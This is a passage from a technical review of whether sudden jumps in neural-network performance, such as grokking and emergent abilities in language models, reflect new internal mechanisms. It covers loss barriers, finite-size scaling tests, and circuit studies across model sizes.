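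They then used barriers to change the network's mechanisms. Their fine-tuning method adds two terms to the training loss. One raises the loss along the line back to the original network, and the other makes the network represent images similarly whether or not they have boxes. The table gives accuracy when 60 per cent of the original training images had boxes. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

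| Fine-tuning method | Photographs without boxes | Boxes in random positions | Photograph swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| With barrier and matching terms | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still relied on the box when it contradicted the photograph. The new method removed that dependence with little loss of accuracy on photographs without boxes. Separate tests of the two terms showed that both were important. The barrier term pushes the network towards a different mechanism, and the matching term selects the intended one.

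Their definition of a mechanism is too narrow for studying jumps. Two networks count as similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected, so the definition covers which features a network uses but not how it combines them. A network that switched from one algorithm to another while using the same features could count as unchanged. The conjecture also applies only to pairs of networks that both have low loss on the same data. Most checkpoints from before a jump don't meet this condition on the task where performance jumps, and in grokking they meet it only on the training examples.

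### Weight-decay pulses before grokking

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, measured loss barriers in networks that grok. They used three small tasks: deciding whether two numbers have the same parity, finding the parity of three bits among 50, and adding modulo 67. After a network had fitted its training examples, they raised or lowered its weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored the original value and continued training. They applied these pulses at ten strengths from saved states 25 epochs apart, producing 239,260 branches from 70 runs.

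For each branch, the study interpolated between the checkpoint where that branch first reached 95 per cent test accuracy and the checkpoint where the undisturbed run first did. It therefore compares two generalizing solutions, not the states before and after grokking.

In their example run on the even-or-odd task, the network fitted its training examples by epoch 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Pulses before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of grokking unpredictably and often led to solutions separated by a loss barrier from the one reached without a pulse. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, pulses of higher weight decay predictably brought grokking forward, and pulses of lower weight decay delayed it. The barriers fell towards zero at about the same time.

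Like the image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues, the network seems to have settled into one connected region well before its performance reflected this. Test accuracy was still at chance at that point. The restricted loss, which fell early in the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, began to fall here only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

The result is evidence against the idea that the network settles on its solution at the moment of the jump. It does not show how the solution develops once training stays within one region, where a mechanism could strengthen steadily or form mostly in a late burst.

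It is uncertain how far the result extends. The 30 runs on the even-or-odd task came from a pool of 1,000, of which only 105 had the long plateau and sharp rise the experiment needed. On modular addition, where Lin and Wang did not select runs, barriers were already low well before the timing effects became orderly. Later pulses also leave a branch less time to drift. To address this, Lin and Wang plotted the update directions in three runs, where pulses only 500 epochs apart led to visibly different paths. This is weaker evidence than the full-length reruns Frankle and colleagues used.

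Measuring the barrier only in test loss can also miss a change that is visible in training loss. In another experiment, Lin and Wang replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The barrier in test loss stayed near zero through most of the run, but the barrier in training loss was large early on and collapsed late.

### Reordered neurons

The branches that Lin and Wang separated with early pulses had all learned to apply the same rule to at least 95 per cent of unseen examples, but there were still loss barriers between them. The branches may have used different algorithms, or the same algorithm on different neurons.

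Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged but moves it to a different point in weight space. A layer of 128 neurons, the size Lin and Wang used on the even-or-odd task, has about 10^215 possible orderings. Interpolating between two orderings averages the weights of neurons with unrelated roles, which can create a loss barrier between networks that compute the same function.

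Other symmetries also create loss barriers between copies of the same mechanism. In the network whose output is ab, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give the correct output of 1. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.25, the output is 1.56 and the loss is 0.16.

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to remove such barriers by first matching up the neurons. Entezari and others conjectured that separately trained networks are linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. Early tests supported this only for networks 16 to 32 times the usual width with a particular kind of normalization. Later work covered other kinds of normalization and, with a broader set of symmetries, transformers. In the image classifiers that Kiss and colleagues trained at one or two times the usual width, large barriers remained after matching. A barrier that remains after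 matching could come from a different mechanism, a symmetry that the method ignores, or a poor match.

Juneja and colleagues and Lubana and colleagues both tried matching neurons, and their barriers remained. Lin and Wang did not, arguing that each pair of networks shares its history up to the pulse. That argument is stronger for nearby checkpoints of a single run, whose neurons have had little time to exchange roles, but weaker for checkpoints far apart in training. In the Pythia models, the neurons responsible for subject–verb agreement changed almost entirely while accuracy held steady.

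### Distance travelled

Barriers also tend to grow with the distance between the endpoints. For two points on the zero-loss circle, the barrier is d⁴/16, where d is the straight-line distance between them. Halving that distance makes the barrier 16 times smaller, even though both endpoints still have zero loss.

Weights may move quickly during a jump, whatever its cause. If they do, two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart across the jump are farther apart in weight space than two equally spaced checkpoints on a plateau, so a larger barrier between them may reflect only that distance.

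Juneja and colleagues found that the plain distance between the weights of their BERT models grouped the models very strongly and predicted their strategies well. They considered whether all the models might sit around the rim of one symmetrical hump in the loss, so that distance alone would set the barrier. The relation between distance and barrier differed somewhat between pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. This is evidence against that extreme case, but the division was not sharp. The fine-tuning experiments of Lubana and colleagues have a similar weakness, since a large learning rate usually moves the weights further as well as changing the mechanism. Comparing pairs of checkpoints that are equally far apart would separate the two effects.

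### Flat paths with steep sides

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) found in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that curvature can keep training from moving freely between solutions even when a path of low loss joins them.

A valley with a level floor can still have a barrier if its walls become steeper towards the middle. Noise from random batches pushes the weights sideways, and where the walls are steep, the slope pushes them back and along the valley towards the wider part. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic barrier because it comes from how much room the weights have, not from the height of the floor. In their simple model, the time the weights spend at a point is proportional to 1/√g, where g is the curvature of the walls. (Their formula gives 1/g because it leaves out a factor of one half.) If the curvature is ten times as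 high in the middle, the weights spend about a third as much time there as in an equal length of valley near the ends. If there are 20 such steep directions instead of one, they spend about a ten-billionth as much.

To test this, the researchers joined separately trained image classifiers by curved paths of low loss. The curvature of the loss rose sharply along the paths and fell again near the ends. They then started training from points partway along a path and repeatedly pulled the weights back onto it. The weights drifted to the nearest end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which add noise, made the drift faster.

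They also repeated the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues. The loss barrier between copies shrank quickly as the split came later in training, while a bump in curvature persisted even for later splits. A network can therefore be confined to one region after the loss barriers around it have disappeared. But a bump in curvature does not show that the regions on either side contain different mechanisms, and copies that split late share most of their training.

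### Barriers across a jump

A limited search found no study that measured the loss barrier between checkpoints from before and after a claimed jump. The evidence linking barriers to mechanisms comes from networks trained separately to completion, fine-tuned networks and perturbed branches.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that grokking happens when noise carries a trapped network over a barrier. In its simplified model, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size would lengthen a wait of 100 of the model's natural time units to 10,000. This cannot explain every case of grokking, since the networks of Nanda and colleagues and of Lin and Wang grokked while training on all their examples at every step, which leaves no noise from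 random batches. The barrier in this model is the lowest pass out of the trapped network's region, rather than the barrier along a straight line between checkpoints. In the circle example, that pass has a height of zero.

A direct test would save closely spaced checkpoints around a jump and compare equally distant pairs before the jump, pairs after it, and pairs with one checkpoint on each side. If the loss along the path between two checkpoints rose above the loss at both of them only for pairs that straddle the jump, and matching neurons between the checkpoints did not remove the rise, that would be good evidence for a new mechanism.

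The addition network of Nanda and colleagues would be a good first test case because its final mechanism is known. If the dial method forms gradually and the visible jump comes from removing memorized answers, a barrier in training loss should be more likely between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 than across the jump.

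## Does the jump sharpen as the problem grows?

A loss barrier is measured between two checkpoints of one network, but testing for a phase transition in the physics sense requires training many networks on increasingly large versions of the same task.

### How physicists tell a transition from a crossover

When iron becomes magnetic as it cools, temperature is the control parameter and magnetization is the order parameter. In a finite sample, the magnetization rises over a range of temperatures. At a true transition this range shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while at a crossover it stops shrinking at a nonzero width.

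A few small samples may not be enough to distinguish a transition from a crossover. In three samples, each twice the size of the last, a transition might have widths of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, while a crossover whose width levels off at 0.04 might have widths of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. These are hard to tell apart if the measurements are noisy. Finite-size scaling is a set of methods for distinguishing transitions from crossovers by comparing systems of different sizes.

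One method uses the susceptibility, which is the variance of the order parameter m multiplied by the system size. The susceptibility peaks near the change. As system size increases, the peak grows without limit if the change is a true transition and levels off if it is a crossover.

Another uses the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over many samples or runs. The table gives its value for some simple cases.

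| Values of m across runs | U |
|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 0 | 0 |
| Bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 | 0.54 |
| The same nonzero value in every run | 0.67 |
| 0 in four fifths of runs, 5 in the rest | −0.67 |
| One peak at 0 with a long exponential tail | −1 |

In a magnet, U moves towards 0 on the disordered side and towards 2/3 on the ordered side as the sample grows, so the curves for different sizes cross near the transition. According to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), a single shared crossing can confirm a continuous transition, and the lack of one may indicate a crossover. In a first-order transition, two states coexist near the transition point, as water and vapour do, so the distribution of m has two peaks and U has a deep minimum.

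### Modular addition with larger primes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied these methods to a two-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo a prime p. They used p as the system size. Their control parameter was the training fraction f, the share of the p² possible pairs that are in the training set.

Their order parameter describes the network's internals. They passed unseen pairs through the network, recorded its last hidden representation of each pair, and found the perpendicular directions in which these representations varied most. Then they computed

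m = ln(variance in the five leading directions / variance in all the others).

m is 0 when the five leading directions hold 50 per cent of the variance, 2.2 when they hold 90 per cent, and 6.9 when they hold 99.9 per cent. The value for each run is the average of m over the last 40 measurements, which cover 1,000 training steps.

The first experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds for each combination, totaling 6,500 runs. As p grew, m rose more steeply with f. The Binder curves crossed near f = 0.39, and the crossings did not drift significantly as p increased. A second experiment used six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds. The curves crossed near f = 0.42, and the spread of the crossings was 0.019, compared with 0.057 in the first experiment.

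| Result | First grid | Dense grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where curves cross | 0.39 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The narrower spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second experiment could only detect crossings between 0.36 and 0.46. Crossings scattered uniformly at random over that window would average 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.029. Bi and colleagues also kept only the main cluster of crossings, which narrows the spread further.

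Another problem is that the order parameter m depends on how many frequencies a network uses, which may explain some of the variation between seeds. The dial method for modular addition needs two directions for each frequency, a sine and a cosine. If a network used five equally strong frequencies, its variance would be spread over ten directions and m would be 0. A network that used the same method with two frequencies would have a very high m. Bi and colleagues got similar crossings when they counted three leading directions instead of five, but a weaker separation with ten.

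### One alternative model

To test for a crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted the peak susceptibility at each prime p with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the AIC difference depends only on the fit. If each prime supplied one data point, the difference of 11.4 means that the levelling curve had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law, and the difference of 16.8 on the dense grid means that it had 16 times the squared error.

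This is good evidence against that particular levelling curve. The curve can grow no faster than in proportion to p, so it can rise at most 2.7-fold between p = 149 and p = 397. If the jump were a crossover whose peak grew faster than that at first and levelled off only around p = 1,000, the power law would still fit better than this curve. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple saturating model.

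The range of sizes is also narrow, with the largest prime only 7.5 times the smallest. *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026), which studies a physical system, restricts its analysis to lattices large enough for the scaling laws to apply. Bi and colleagues could not estimate how large a correction their smaller primes need.

The same limitation affects the rate of sharpening. In finite-size scaling, the width of a transition shrinks as p^(−1/ν), where ν is a constant estimated from the data. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which primes they compared. From p = 53 to p = 251, the transition would become about 2 times narrower if 1/ν were 0.5 and about 100 times narrower if it were 3.0. The curves do sharpen over the sizes tested, but the rate is almost unknown.

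### A negative cumulant with a single peak

The two experiments gave conflicting evidence about the kind of transition. On the first grid, the extrapolated minimum of U was near zero, which slightly favours a continuous transition. On the dense grid, the two largest primes had negative minima, as expected for a first-order transition. But the distribution of m across seeds had a single peak at every condition examined, whereas a first-order transition should give two. Bi and colleagues therefore left the order of the transition unresolved.

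The two findings are compatible. As the exponential case in the table shows, a distribution with one peak and a long tail can give a strongly negative U. Because the formula uses fourth powers, a few unusual runs are enough. If 47 of 50 seeds had m = 1 and three had m = 6, U would be −1.7. The test for two peaks would not count those three runs as a second state, since it requires balanced groups.

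The network's width may also have contributed. Bi and colleagues kept it at 128 throughout so that only the task would grow. Nine of the 13 primes on the first grid are below 128, but all six on the dense grid are above it. Once the network has more numbers to represent than dimensions, it may behave differently for reasons unrelated to a phase transition. Bi and colleagues warn that capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger primes. Repeating the dense grid with a width of 512 would help show whether the negative minima come from the task or from the limited width.

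*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) varies network size instead, from 820,000 to 85 million weights. It tests only three strengths of weight decay at these sizes, which it describes as too few for a full finite-size analysis.

### Sharpening with data or with time

Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and measured each network at the end of training. Their result therefore compares finished networks, as the GPT-3 jumps do. A network could take 20,000 steps to reorganize and still contribute to a sharp boundary in f, as long as it finished reorganizing before it was measured.

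The boundary may also depend on the length of training, which was at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At f = 0.39, that is about 18,700 passes through the training set for p = 53 and about 330 for p = 397. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained perceptrons in 384 configurations and found that the time to grok falls roughly as the square of the amount of data. If that rule held here, and the boundary only reflected which runs had time to grok, training for ten times as long would move the boundary from about 0.39 to about 0.13.

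*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026) gives an example of such a time limit. Opus and Lu trained 16 networks to add modulo 113 at each of three training fractions, for up to 40,000 epochs. None generalized at a fraction of 0.25, 11 did at 0.30 and all 16 did at 0.40. The successful runs at 0.30 all stopped at epoch 31,063 or later, so the other five might have succeeded with a longer limit, as the high-norm runs of Truong and colleagues did. Opus and Lu caution that each fraction used a different split of the pairs, which could also have affected the success rates.

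A time limit on training could make the outcome depend more sharply on the training fraction f as the modulus p grows, even without a phase transition in the final states. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a finite-size analysis over seven moduli, in which the relative spread between runs in grokking time shrinks as a power of p. If grokking times are inversely proportional to the square of f, a time limit gives a boundary that extends about 0.04 on either side of f = 0.39 when those times vary by 20 per cent, and about 0.01 when they vary by 5 per cent.

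That spread does not measure abruptness either, since runs that all jump at about epoch 10,000 may each take 3,000 epochs to complete the jump. The direct test would be to compute the abruptness ratio of an internal measure, such as the excluded loss, within each run and check whether the ratio falls towards zero as p grows.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a first-order transition mathematically. They studied networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until they reached equilibrium, where the statistics of the weights stop changing. Their mean-field theory assumes that each neuron responds only to the average effect of all the others.

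In one of the tasks Rubin and colleagues study, the correct output depends on a single direction in the input, through a linear part and a cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. With little data, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around 0. Past a critical point, an overlap near 1 becomes as probable as one near 0, and some neurons switch. Each switch reduces the network's error, which weakens the pressure on the remaining neurons to switch. Switched and unswitched neurons therefore coexist over a range of conditions, and Rubin and colleagues compare the switched ones to droplets forming in vapour.

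The critical point depends on one combination of settings,

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of neurons, σ² the noise strength and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. The theory puts the transition at u ≈ 30.2. For their starting network, with 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, this corresponds to a noise strength of 0.18. They trained an ensemble of 200 networks at different scales, increasing the width, input size and data together. As the scale grew, a sharp transition developed at about 0.18. This is a proper finite-size test, and the match between prediction and experiment is good evidence for the theory in this task.

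Their evidence for modular addition is weaker. They solved the equations numerically and reported that the results agree with earlier experiments by Gromov. The equations assume that the network trains on every possible pair, so there are no unseen pairs and no memorizing solution for the network to leave. In the solution for p = 401, individual neurons switch discontinuously, but the two kinds of neuron coexist between noise strengths of about 0.227 and 0.175, and the network's error falls continuously, by 30 per cent across that range.

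This theory predicts two groups of neurons inside each network, but the runs could still all look alike. The single peak that Bi and colleagues found is therefore not evidence against it. A histogram of neurons from networks trained near f = 0.4 would be a better test.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* tests for another sign of a first-order transition, dependence on the starting state. A three-layer linear network trained from random weights reached the best solution in about 10 epochs. When training started from a poorer solution, reached earlier under stronger weight decay, the network stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly. This shows that the network can get stuck in a poorer solution, but the researchers had put it there, and training from random weights avoided it.

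### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Cooling a liquid quickly can leave its molecules in a disordered solid, a glass, which then settles very slowly into a more stable arrangement. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose that a network's fast memorization resembles the quick cooling and its slow generalization resembles the settling, with no barrier to cross between them.

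Zhang and colleagues estimated the entropy of a one-layer transformer, the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. At low training loss, generalizing solutions took up far more volume than memorizing ones. A first-order transition should leave a bottleneck between them, a range of intermediate accuracies with less volume than either end. They found no bottleneck on the two arithmetic tasks where the model grokked. Ordinary training stayed far from the most probable states until the model generalized. When they held the weight norm at 30, which largely removed the delay in generalization, training stayed close to those states.

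They also built an optimizer that explores weight space more widely. It generalized after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the weight norm rose to about 175. This supports their view that grokking depends on how training moves through weight space, and shows that a low norm isn't necessary for generalization.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, but they tested only p = 67, training on half of the pairs. They argue that test accuracy depends smoothly on training loss in the most probable states, but even a first-order transition is smooth in a finite system. The absence of a bottleneck is better evidence, though a bottleneck should be clearest near the critical training fraction, which Bi and colleagues put at about 0.4 for a different transformer. At 0.5, the generalizing state may already dominate. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge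 that their network and data differ from those of Rubin and colleagues.

Bi and colleagues argue that shared crossings and sharpening fit a transition better than slow relaxation. But slow relaxation with a time limit could also sharpen the boundary, so their data do not rule out the glass account. Mapping the entropy at f = 0.4 for several primes would test both accounts, because a first-order transition should produce a bottleneck that deepens as p grows, but the map for p = 67 alone took about 6,000 hours of GPU time.

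## Do new abilities in language models involve new mechanisms?

Grokking experiments use networks small enough to train hundreds of times. The jumps that started the dispute over thresholded readout appeared in language models with billions of weights, and most were found by comparing fully trained models of different sizes. This rules out several ways of looking for a new mechanism.

### Comparing models that share no weights

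No straight line joins a model with 1.3 billion weights to one with 6.7 billion, so there is no loss barrier to measure, and no weight movement either. Direct patching fails too, because the two models' internal lists of numbers usually have different lengths, and a given head in one has no counterpart in the other. (Researchers could train a translation between the models, but the translation might then do part of the task itself.)

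| Test | Does it work between models of different sizes? |
|---|---|
| Rescoring with a continuous metric | Yes |
| Ablation | Yes, in each model separately |
| Internal measures defined by function, such as attention to the correct earlier position | Yes |
| Changing the architecture or data | Yes, by retraining at each size |
| Patching one model's values into the other | No |
| Loss barrier, weight movement | No |
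| Curvature, local learning coefficient | Each model has a value, but it also depends on the number of weights |

The definition of a new mechanism also needs adjusting. It is based on comparing the computations behind a network's correct answers at two checkpoints, but a small model that fails a task has few correct answers to examine. The adjusted definition should depend on whether the small model carries out the larger model's computation weakly or not at all.

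A skill can also appear suddenly as model size increases because larger models may learn it earlier in training, as Baherwani and colleagues found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 100 million weights learns a skill at step 200,000, and that this time halves whenever the size quadruples. If every model trains for 143,000 steps, the 100-million-weight model never learns the skill, while a 400-million-weight model learns it at step 100,000. The finished models differ sharply, although the smaller one only needed to train for longer.

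### Three replies to the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some jumps between model sizes disappear when answers can earn partial credit. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted this for some tasks but argued that the jumps still matter, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. He also granted that accuracy might rise smoothly if researchers could test every model size, but said that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the curve.

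In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak compared the jumps in ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak thinks this sharpness is real for reasoning, because every step in a long chain of reasoning must be correct, just as exact match requires every token to be correct. Researchers often cannot break a task into its steps before a model solves it, so they may not be able to predict which tasks the next model will solve, even with a precise forecast of the loss.

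These arguments concern usefulness and prediction. Someone who believes every jump comes from thresholded readout could accept both arguments, since Barak's chain of steps is a threshold on a smoothly improving quantity.

Other parts of the dispute bear on internals indirectly. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that jumps remain in the literature even with single-step predictions or continuous metrics. If he is right, errors compounding over a long answer cannot explain the single-step jumps. The article gives no example, but Wei does. On a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink as models grow, and several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same size. This is good evidence that the jump is not an artefact of exact-match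 scoring, but weaker evidence of a new mechanism, because the softmax can turn a steadily rising attention score into a steep fall in loss, as in the verb example.

Wei's most interesting case is U-shaped scaling, in which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. A single steadily improving quantity scored against a threshold cannot produce this pattern, because the score would never fall. At least two things must be changing, perhaps a growing tendency to give a plausible wrong answer and an ability to avoid it that develops later, though both could still grow smoothly.

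None of the three replies examines the inside of a model, which some researchers think is necessary for using the word "emergence." *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes emergence as a reorganization that allows a new, often shorter, description of a system. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such framework as a challenge to researchers to find an internal mechanism behind each claimed ability instead of relying on accuracy curves.

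### Some runs succeed and others fail

Scaling curves usually show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size, differing only in their random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the digits of the answer in reverse order, and were then tested on 40-digit addition.

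At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy rose gradually, apart from a larger change between two and three layers.

Training only one model at each size can make a gradual rise in the chance of success look like a threshold. If the chances of success at four increasing sizes are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, one run at each size gives a clean switch from failure to success 54 per cent of the time. U-shaped curves can arise in a similar way. On a counting task, average accuracy across all runs fell over some range of sizes while the average among successful runs kept rising.

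Zhao and colleagues also found that no one-layer model, however wide, learned to add numbers longer than those it had trained on, although these models were perfect on the trained lengths. Similarly, the ordinary one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues could not form induction heads. The failure on longer sums suggests that the method for them needs an arrangement of parts that does not fit in one layer.

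To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which has no cutoff, and the groups remained. They conclude that each model firmly knows or does not know the skill. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because a steep but continuous measure can also split runs into groups. In the verb example, suppose the hidden attention scores of 100 runs are spread evenly from 2 to 10 at one training step. A quarter of the runs then have a loss between 5.4 and 5.9, another quarter have a loss below 0.05, and the rest are scattered thinly in between. The losses form two clusters although the attention scores do not. This explanation may be wrong, since it requires the runs to differ by 8,000 steps' worth of progress, but only examining the failed runs' internal workings could exclude it.

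They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer with 80 different seeds, then continued training on a mixture of news and exam questions. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, the models with 0.5 billion weights split into a group scoring near 0 per cent and a group scoring 25 per cent or more. Random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent, so the groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer with a valid option. All the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around or above chance on the same mixture. However, they trained for five passes through the data and the smaller models for only two, so size may not be the only reason they did better.

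Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment gives better evidence for different mechanisms. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. A model that scores 0 is consistently applying the other rule, which noise or slow progress would not explain. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent. The larger models seem to have settled on consistent rules that the smaller ones lacked, although they inferred this only from the models' answers.

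### The same circuit at different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared models by what their parts do, a method that also works for models with no weights in common. They studied circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and behaviour in models with up to 12 billion. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they corrupted all the others.

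Their most detailed comparison used indirect object identification, the task of naming Mary rather than John. In the model with 160 million weights, some heads detect which name has occurred twice. Later heads use this output to steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the model's performance depended on each of these links, at many checkpoints and in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed stable even as other heads took over the roles of individual heads. But the smallest model did not use one type of head for detecting repeated names, and larger models had larger circuits.

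The heads that copy the name formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens in all these models, at or just before the point where the models began to solve the task. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn the task sooner. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned it about as slowly as the one with 160 million. This result and that of Baherwani and colleagues can both be right, because their largest model had only 410 million weights.

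The comparison leaves a large gap in the evidence about emergent abilities because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do. Most of their models succeeded, so there was no jump between sizes to explain. The exception was the model with 70 million weights, which never learned to identify the indirect object, and they left it out of this circuit comparison. Measuring the same links in that model would have shown whether it had a weak version of the circuit or none. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow more kinds of solution and may not show the same stability, and that all their models come from one family.

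### Two changes in attention, far apart in time

Some internal changes depend more on a model's stage of training than on its size. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed attention heads through the training of three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights in total because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative perceptrons.

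Xu looked for induction heads and for attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. The table gives the first checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each model reached a milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10 per cent of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
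| 30 per cent | 80 | 264 | 104 |
| 50 per cent | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70 per cent | Not reached | 264 | 1,677 |

In one of the two models trained on DCLM, half the heads had become attention sinks only after 11 times as many tokens as the induction heads took to form, and in the other only after 21 times as many. These are separate changes, so the phrase "the phase transition in attention" is ambiguous. The formation times are upper limits, especially for OLMoE, whose earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and already contains induction heads.

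Xu describes the growth of sinks as a sharp phase transition in OLMo and a gradual rise in the other two models. In OLMo, the share of sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between consecutive checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. But the interval between these checkpoints is longer than all the training before it, so the change could have been slow. The share is also a thresholded readout, because a head counts as a sink once its attention to the first token reaches 30 times a baseline level. If many heads in OLMo drifted upwards together, they would cross this threshold together. Plotting the average attention to the first token would show whether they did. With one training run per model, the contrast between OLMo and OLMoE might also be due to chance.

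Xu also tested early induction heads that later stopped behaving like induction heads. In Pythia, these heads became sinks. Removing them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10 percentage points when they first formed, but had no effect at the end of training. One head in OLMoE instead began attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is a step in the induction circuit. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3 points, when the whole model scored only 4 or 5 per cent. A head can therefore lose the pattern that identified it and still contribute to the same computation, so counting induction heads is a poor test of whether the mechanism changed.

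Xu did not test whether any new ability appeared along with the sinks. The study shows when internal changes occur in models of about the same size, but not which of those changes matter for abilities that only larger models have.

### Arithmetic

Multi-digit arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent ability, and the one whose internal mechanisms researchers have examined most closely. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced how Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, solves problems such as 226 − 68. The answer, 158, is a single token, so exact-match scoring does not compound errors across several tokens.

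The model relies on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as the first number being even, and add a little to the score of answers that fit, rather than on a memorized table or the method taught in school. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a recognizable pattern. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching sums from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points.

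The researchers then examined Pythia-6.9B at checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of neurons formed gradually. At every checkpoint, removing 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero, which is evidence that the model was not relying on another method. They concluded that the mechanism grew steadily and did not replace an earlier one.

That describes the period after the model could add. The researchers began at step 23,000 because it was the earliest of their checkpoints with good arithmetic, so they didn't observe the ability appearing. An earlier method or a burst of new neurons could have appeared and disappeared before then. The obvious next step would be to repeat the analysis on the earlier checkpoints, which are public.

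If the account also holds for smaller models, it could explain the jump between sizes without any reorganization. As an invented example, suppose each neuron adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the right answer, which start at −5. The model then gets the answer right 10 per cent of the time with 28 such neurons and 90 per cent of the time with 72. If the number of neurons is proportional to the size of the model, a model 2.6 times as large is enough to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Any two neighbouring GPT-3 sizes that OpenAI's public interface offered differed by more than that, so many small, steadily accumulating contributions could look like a jump on the size axis used in most plots.

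A bag of heuristics also fits poorly with the view that emergence means a shorter description. Ablation can confirm that the neurons are a definite mechanism, but listing them takes a lot of space.

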